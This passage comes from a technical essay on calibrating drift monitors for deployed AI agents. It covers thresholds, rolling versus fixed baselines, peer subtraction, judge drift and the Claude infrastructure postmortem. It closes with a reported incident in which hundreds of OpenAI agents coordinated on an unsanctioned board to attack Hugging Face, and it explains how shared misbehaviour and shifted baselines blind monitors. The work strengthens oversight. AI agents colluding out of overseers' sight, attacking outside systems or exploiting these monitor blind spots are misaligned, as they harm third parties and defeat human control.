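An operator can have enough data and still set the wrong threshold. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a monitor for banks' AI agents that converts the text of an agent's reasoning into a list of 128 numbers. The baseline is the average list from a set of approved test runs, and the monitor measures how far the average of the latest 100 live runs has moved from it.

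To set the threshold, the operator has to know how large this distance gets when nothing has changed. A common method repeatedly splits the test runs into two halves and measures the distance between them. When Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated this with 500 test runs and a target false-positive rate of 5%, the actual rate was about 90%.

The reason is that chance differences depend on the size of both samples. The variance of the gap between two averages is proportional to

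1/(size of first sample) + 1/(size of second sample)

Two halves of 250 give 0.008, while a baseline of 500 and a live window of 100 give 0.012, which is 50% more. This increase matters more here than it might for a single measure because the distance combines 128 numbers, whose chance variations largely average out. If the noise is spread evenly over those numbers, the distance typically varies by only about 12% from one sample to the next, so a 50% increase puts nearly every normal window above the threshold.

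With a short history, the same method errs in the opposite direction and sets the threshold much too high. The baseline for low-risk agents has only 50 runs. Comparing two halves of 25 runs gives 0.08, while the real comparison gives 0.03. In the simulation, the threshold was 0.126 when it should have been about 0.052, and the monitor understated the seriousness of a real change in one agent.

To fix this, the software imitates the real comparison by drawing a mock baseline of 500 runs and a mock window of 100 from the test runs and recording the distance between them. It repeats this 1,000 times and sets the threshold at the value that 5% of the distances exceed. With thresholds set this way, the monitor flagged all seven agents that had changed and none of the ten that had not. The changes were easy to detect, since they produced distances of 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. The data were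 artificial and came from a single simulation run. Narayanan and Nagaraj also acknowledge that the method may set thresholds too low if live sessions are correlated or more varied than the test runs.

For a new deployment, the threshold is worth recalculating as the history grows, because a threshold that is right for a baseline of 50 sessions is wrong for a baseline of 500.

### Ways to shorten the wait

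An operator can generate a history before release by running the agent on test tasks. Narayanan and Nagaraj require at least 500 runs for agents in the highest risk tier, 200 for the middle tier and 50 for the lowest. The tasks have to cover the agent's documented work, and people have to check the reasoning in at least a tenth of the runs. If the provider changes the underlying language model, the bank suspends the agent, discards the baseline and builds a new one.

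Running a few tasks many times adds less information than the same number of live sessions. Suppose the within-deployment variance is 25, of which 20 comes from differences between requests and 5 from randomness in how the agent handles the same request. The mean of 1,000 runs on ten tasks is about as accurate as the mean of 12 live sessions. Running 1,000 different tasks once each would be as accurate as 1,000 live sessions if the tasks resembled live requests.

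The main assumption is that test tasks resemble live ones. Good test design can make this false, because testers deliberately include many difficult cases. If a fifth of the test tasks are edge cases that average 40 calls and the rest average 20, the mean is 24 and the standard deviation is 9.4. The three-standard-deviation threshold is then 52 calls, compared with 35 for the other tasks alone. The operator can correct this by weighting each task by how common it is in live use, but has to know or guess those frequencies.

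Test runs also describe the agent only as it was when it was tested. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent that keeps a memory between sessions is no longer quite the system the testers examined, even if nobody has changed it. A baseline from test runs is therefore safer for an agent that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones.

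Replaying old requests gives a more realistic mix of tasks. When developers release a new version, the operator can run last month's logged requests through it and compare the two versions request by request. With the variances above, the difference between two versions on the same request has a variance of 10, compared with 50 for the difference between two unrelated sessions. A hundred replayed requests therefore give as precise an estimate of the change in the mean as 500 unrelated sessions from each version. The operator could then add the measured change to the old baseline and continue using it.

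Replay needs an earlier version with a usable log. It also assumes that the new version changes the number of calls by a similar amount across requests, and that the operator can reproduce the environment. If the new version queries a database or questions a customer in a way that the old one never did, the log contains no reply. Nobody appears to have published a test of replay as a way to build baselines for agents, so its practical value is uncertain.

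A deployment with no earlier version can start with a baseline from the whole pool or a peer group, then use partial pooling to move gradually to its own. This assumes that the new deployment resembles the others. A monitor can also start with a small history of the deployment's own data and keep updating it. Does and colleagues describe charts that do this, and warn that the charts can absorb abnormal values into the baseline. One proposed safeguard is to delay adding new values to the baseline, which gives staff time to notice a fault.

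We think the best use of limited data is to estimate the mean from a deployment's own sessions and the spread and tail from other deployments. For each existing deployment, the operator subtracts the deployment's mean from its past sessions, then pools the differences across deployments. A hundred deployments with 50 sessions each supply 5,000 differences, enough to estimate a margin that about 1 in 1,000 exceeds, without assuming any particular distribution. The threshold for a new deployment is that margin plus the deployment's own mean, which can be estimated from about 25 sessions. The quiet agent would have a usable threshold in nine days instead of 333.

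This assumes that sessions vary around the mean in the same way in every deployment. The operator can soon check part of this assumption, since 25 sessions are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 14% and so recognise an agent with twice the usual spread. But those sessions provide almost no information about the tail. If one normal session in 200 were extremely long in this deployment and nowhere else, the operator would have only a 12% chance of seeing one among the first 25. The operator would probably learn of such sessions from false alerts, and would need about a thousand local sessions before the deployment's own history could replace the borrowed margin.

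## Which kinds of drift each baseline can see

Even with plenty of history, an operator has to choose which past days a monitor should compare with today. A monitor can detect a slow change by comparing today with a deployment's first month, but miss the same change if it compares today with the last four weeks. An operator who has data from other deployments must also choose whether to compare today's behavior with how those deployments behaved in the past or how they are behaving today.

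### Four references and four changes

The table applies four reference distributions to one deployment's daily average of tool calls per session.

| Reference | Sudden change in one deployment | Slow change in one deployment | Change shared by all deployments | Fault present from the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own history, fixed | Visible | Visible after a delay | Visible, but looks local | Hidden |
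| Own history, rolling | Visible until the window absorbs it | Often hidden | Visible if sudden, but looks local | Hidden |
| Pool's past | Visible only if large | Visible only once large | Visible in the average over all deployments | Visible only if large |
| Other deployments, same days | Visible only if large | Visible only once large | Hidden | Visible only if large |

Suppose the deployment has 25 sessions a day, its daily average has a normal standard deviation of 1 call, and the monitor's threshold is three standard deviations. As with the earlier batches of 25 sessions, a rise of 3 calls reaches the threshold of the deployment's own fixed baseline. An average deployment has to rise by about 26 calls to reach the threshold of the pooled baseline. If the average rises slowly, by 0.2 calls a day, it reaches the deployment's own threshold after 15 days and the pooled one after 131.

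A fault present from the first day can be detected only by comparison with other deployments, and only if it is large. Even the agent that has averaged 45 calls since launch is 2.9 standard deviations above the pooled mean, just below the threshold. Comparing it with a peer group that varies less would flag it.

Baselines differ in whether they detect a change shared by all deployments. Suppose a model update adds 6 calls to every session in a hundred deployments. Each deployment moves by only 0.7 of the pool's standard deviations, so a monitor that scores each one against the pool's past raises few alerts. But the average over all hundred normally varies by only about 0.1 call from day to day, so a rise of 6 is unmistakable. Comparing each deployment with the others on the same days doesn't reveal the change, because they have all risen too. This can be an advantage. If a public holiday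 brings harder requests to every agent, the same-day comparison raises no alerts, while a fixed baseline raises them everywhere.

### Why a rolling baseline misses slow change

Suppose a deployment's average rises by b calls every day, and the monitor compares today with the mean of the previous W days. Yesterday's average was b lower than today's, the day before's was 2b lower, and the oldest day's was Wb lower. Today therefore exceeds the window's mean by

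b × (1 + 2 + … + W) / W = b(W + 1)/2

If an agent's calls per session rise by 0.2 each day, then once the 28-day window is full, today's count is 2.9 calls above the window's mean, just below the threshold of 3. The gap stops growing at that point, so it is still below the threshold after 100 days, when the agent makes 20 more calls per session than it did at the start.

The monitor still raises an alert on about 46% of days, because the daily average varies by about 1 call, which is enough to push it over the threshold. An operator would notice that many alerts. Slower drift triggers far fewer. At 0.1 calls a day, the gap is 1.45 calls and the monitor raises an alert on about 6% of days. At 0.05 calls a day, it does so on about 1%.

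These figures assume that the monitor already knows the normal day-to-day variation. If it calculates the standard deviation from the same 28 days, the rise inflates it. With a rise of 0.2 calls a day, the standard deviation almost doubles to 1.9, the threshold moves to 5.8 calls above the window's mean, and the monitor alerts on fewer than 1% of days. A steeper rise would not help, because the standard deviation grows along with the gap between the current day's calls and the window's mean. Any steady rise scores on average no more than about 1.8 standard deviations.

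A simple rolling mean can miss a steady rise that a static threshold would catch. In the example, the weekly window that AWS suggests for agents still under development would reduce the gap to 0.8 calls, while the rise would reach a static threshold 3 calls above the original average in 15 days. AWS recommends anomaly detection with regularly updated baselines to catch gradual shifts that static thresholds miss, such as a slowly rising escalation rate, but its own software fits its bands with machine learning and may handle trends better than a simple mean does.

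With a fixed baseline, the monitor also raises alerts about legitimate changes. If a new product permanently adds 4 calls to the average session, the monitor alerts on 84% of days until somebody resets the baseline.

A rolling baseline catches sudden changes, but only for a while. After a jump of 6 calls, the gap between the new level and the baseline falls to 3 within two weeks and to zero within four. If developers then repair the fault, any monitor that also checks for falls can flag the return to normal as a new anomaly.

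An operator can still detect slow change with a rolling window by ending the window some time before the current day. If it ended 60 days earlier, the gap in the example would be 14.9 calls. A second, longer window also helps, which is why the AEBA draft pairs a 90-day baseline with its 24-hour one.

Another option is to fit a straight line through the 28 daily averages. The slope has a standard error of 0.023 calls a day, so a rise of 0.2 calls a day is more than eight standard errors from zero. Comparing today with the window's mean discards most of this evidence of drift. However, the calculation treats the days as independent, and runs of bad days or weekly cycles would make the slope less certain.

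There is little direct evidence on how monitors handle anomalies that persist. Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, argue that statistical detectors lose sensitivity when unusual behaviour continues long enough to become part of the baseline, but they rely on older work for this claim. In their own experiment, with 75 login scenarios on a small test network, a statistical detector missed 38 of the 51 suspicious ones. They did not vary how long the suspicious behaviour lasted, so the result does not show whether persistence caused the misses.

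### Subtracting the peers' change

An operator can separate a local fault from a shared one by combining a deployment's own history with that of its peers:

local change = (own average now − own average before) − (peers' average now − peers' average before)

Suppose an order-status agent goes from 8 calls per session to 14 in the week of a model update, while its peers go from 20 to 23. The agent's calls rose by 6 and its peers' by 3, so 3 of the agent's extra calls are probably due to the update and 3 to something local. The agent makes far fewer calls than its peers, but this doesn't affect the result because the formula compares each deployment only with its own past. A direct comparison with the peers would not reveal the local change.

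The operator needs to look at the peers' change as well as the difference between the agent's change and theirs. If calls rise by 6 for both the agent and its peers, the difference is zero, the same as if neither had changed. Counting how many sites drift in the same period, as in the hospital simulation, gives the same information less precisely.

Subtracting the peers' average adds some noise, because that average also varies. With 20 peers that vary independently, the standard deviation rises only from 1 call to 1.02, but with a single peer it rises to 1.4. Subtraction can also remove noise. If half of the day-to-day variance comes from causes that affect every deployment equally, such as a slow database they all use, the standard deviation with 20 peers falls to 0.72. The operator could then detect a local change of about 2.2 calls instead of 3.

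Subtracting the peers' average change from a deployment's own change gives misleading results when a shared change affects deployments by different amounts. Suppose an update makes every session 10% longer, which raises the peers' average from 20 calls to 22. An agent that averaged 40 calls rises by 4, so it appears to have a local fault that adds 2 calls. An agent that averaged 8 rises by only 0.8, so it appears to have improved by 1.2. Comparing ratios of new to old call counts would fix this case, since every deployment's ratio is 1.1.

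Partial rollouts are harder to diagnose. If an update adds 6 calls in half of the deployments and none in the others, the peers' average rises by about 3. Each affected deployment then seems to have a local rise of about 3 calls, and each unaffected one a local fall of about 3, which hides the shared cause. A plot of all the individual changes would make it visible by showing one cluster near 0 and another near 6. If the operator logs the model version with every trace, comparing the versions in the two clusters may immediately reveal the cause.

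If the "before" period is a rolling window, a slow local change disappears from the first half of the formula, as it does from an ordinary rolling baseline. A fault present since launch contributes the same amount before and after, so it cancels out.

### Three faults in the service behind Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in which shared faults were hard to recognise. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping infrastructure faults made some responses from Anthropic's Claude language models worse. Anthropic runs these models on several kinds of hardware and offers them both directly to customers and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI.

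The first problem began on 5 August, when some short requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used the coding tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server. The share of requests affected peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and was below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

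The second fault came from a configuration error on 25 August. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third arose when Anthropic rewrote the software that chooses each next token (the unit of text a model produces). The rewrite removed a December 2024 workaround that had been hiding a deeper compiler bug, and the system then sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic does not say what share of requests these two faults affected.

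Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation and did not start investigating until late in the month. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change.

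Anthropic did not publish the data needed to test the four references on this case, so the rest of the comparison is inference. Suppose a grading program fails 5% of ordinary Sonnet 4 responses and 25% of misrouted ones. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall failure rate from 5% to 5.16%, and misrouting 16% would raise it to 8.2%.

A customer with its own fixed baseline would probably have missed the first stage, because detecting a rise of 0.16 percentage points at three standard errors takes about 167,000 graded responses. Detecting the rise to 8.2% takes about 420, so a busy customer could have detected the worst period within hours. Anthropic could have collected enough responses to detect the first stage too by pooling them across many customers.

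A rolling baseline would have done almost as well as a fixed one. By 29 August, a 28-day window would have included 24 days of mild misrouting, but these would have raised its average failure rate only to about 5.14%, so the second jump would still have stood out. The fault would have been harder to detect for a customer that launched on 30 August, because its baseline would have included the fault from the start.

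The pool's past failure rate would have been a poor reference for a single customer, since failure rates probably differ by several percentage points between tasks such as coding and summarising. Other direct customers on the same days would not have helped much either, because the same fault affected many of them. The most useful peers would have been Sonnet 4 customers on Vertex AI, who used the same model with almost no misrouting. Subtracting the change in their failure rate from the change among Anthropic's direct customers would have left nearly the whole fault visible and suggested that the servers, not the model, were the cause.

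The choice of measure could have made as much difference as the choice of reference. Suppose each session has 20 responses and a misrouted session stays on the wrong server throughout. About 59% of misrouted sessions would then have five or more failures, compared with 0.26% of ordinary ones. Counting such sessions would reveal the 0.8% misrouting with about 21,000 graded responses instead of 167,000. Counting Thai characters in answers to English questions would probably have caught the second fault with any reference, because healthy systems almost never include them in such answers. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It also promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous evaluation of the systems that serve customers.

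Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another wave of complaints, in spring 2026, to three changes in the company's products. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, one had a bug that discarded earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for more than an hour, and one told the model to be brief. Each affected different sessions on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. At first, neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems.

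Customers who built their own software on Claude's API were unaffected. Comparing Anthropic's products with theirs might have shown early that the fault lay in the products and not in the models, although this is also an inference.

### When the grader changes

Tool calls are easy to count, but a measure such as answer quality often depends on a second language model acting as judge. If the judge's provider updates it, scores can fall in every deployment even though no agent has changed. In the table of references, this drop looks the same as a fault shared by all deployments.

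*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two possibilities with anchors, a fixed set of 200 answers that people have already scored. After every five new answers, the current judge rescores one anchor. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from the judge.

The remaining difficulty is deciding when the gap has shifted. A common approach is to run a z-test after every new score, comparing the average of recent gaps with the usual one. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so over 27 independent tests the probability of at least one is about 75%. False alarms accumulate more slowly when the tests use overlapping windows, because those tests are not independent.

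Li's sequential method resembles a series of bets that the judge has changed. The software starts with a stake of 1 and after each anchor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (usual gap − new gap)

The software rescales the gaps to lie between 0 and 1 and chooses the size of the bet, λ, before the new score arrives. For example, if λ is 1, the usual gap is 0.5 and the new gap is 0.4, then the stake grows by 10%. If the judge has not changed, the number that multiplies the stake averages 1, so the stake does not tend to grow. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the stake ever reaching 100 times its starting value is at most 1%, however often anyone checks. Li ran ten of these bets, one for each direction of change in each of five criteria, so the total probability of a false alarm is at most 10%.

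In 60 simulated streams without drift, the repeated z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams for a set of chatbot answers and 67% for a set of summaries. The sequential method raised one in 3% of streams for both sets. These rates come from testing the judge rather than an agent, but the same problem affects any monitor that repeats a test without allowing for the repetition.

The sequential method raises fewer false alarms than the z-test but takes longer to detect a change. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another that scored slightly more generously, the sequential method detected the change in 97% of the chatbot streams, with a median delay of 498 answers, compared with 130 for the z-test. An older method, Page–Hinkley, had false-alarm rates of 8% and 3% after calibration, but detected this change in only 8% of the chatbot streams and 40% of the summary streams.

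The software attributes drift to the judge if the anchors trigger an alarm before the main monitor does, or soon afterwards. With too few anchors, that alarm comes too late. In a test with 50 anchors, one of which was rescored after every 20 answers, the software wrongly attributed 48 of 60 changes in the judge to the system. The method also assumes that the human scores remain valid. If the judge and the system drift at about the same time, the software reports only the judge's drift.

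Comparing deployments on the same days offers some protection against changes in the judge, even without anchors, because such changes should affect all the deployments and cancel out. Li's results suggest they would cancel only partly. A stricter prompt lowered the judge's average coherence score by 0.092 on the chatbot answers and by 0.134 on the summaries. If one deployment wrote summaries and its peers answered questions, subtracting the peers' change would leave an apparent drop of about 0.04 specific to that deployment.

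Li's study also directly tests pooling the monitored stream. When quality fell on only one topic, a monitor that combined all topics never detected the decline, whether the expensive judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers. Monitors that tracked each topic separately detected it at the same cost. Li created the decline artificially, but the result agrees with the earlier arithmetic on how a large stream dilutes a local change.

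### Faults inside the baseline

Most of the comparisons so far assume that the reference data are healthy. Suppose a deployment averages 20 calls per session, but on 5 of the 28 days in its baseline a faulty tool raised the average to 40. The mean of the 28 days is then 23.6 and the standard deviation is about 7.9, so a threshold three standard deviations above the mean is about 47 calls. If the same fault returns, the monitor will miss it.

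Robust estimates reduce this effect. The operator can replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median distance from that median. Multiplying this distance by 1.48 makes it match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. In the example, the threshold would be about 24 calls, and a day with 40 would be well above it.

The median resists faulty days only while they make up less than half of the window. In a 28-day rolling window, it moves to the faulty level on the fifteenth bad day. Robust estimates can also make legitimate but uncommon days look like anomalies. If an agent is always busy on the last three days of the month, those days hardly affect the median, so they may trigger alerts every month.

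Another safeguard is to keep flagged days out of the baseline. This works against sudden faults but not against slow drift, since days that never reach the threshold still enter the baseline. It can also make a rolling baseline behave like a fixed one. After a legitimate jump, the monitor flags every new day, so the baseline never moves to the new level. A person therefore has to decide which flagged days represent the new normal. Someone may also try to shift a baseline on purpose, so the operator should limit who can change the reference data.

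The median across a peer group also becomes unreliable when more than half of the peers are faulty. If each of 20 peers independently had a 10% chance of a fault, the probability that more than half were faulty at once would be less than one in a million. But if all 20 use the same model, and there is a 10% chance that its next update is bad, the probability that they all fail together is 10%, and the median gives no protection against that.

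An extreme example comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's account of METR's findings, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). If those 1,200 agents had been the peer group, taking part would have been normal, because 58% of them did. A monitor that compared each agent with the others on the same days might have flagged the agents that stayed out.

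The 1,200 included only the agents on the board. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous explainer, puts the number under test in the thousands, so the attackers may have been a minority of all the agents in the evaluation, and comparing them with a broader peer group might have exposed them. But these agents were exchanging methods, and misbehaviour shared this way can spread from a minority to a majority while a monitor is running. A fixed baseline from before the agents made contact would not have changed with them, and neither would a rule against attacking outside systems.
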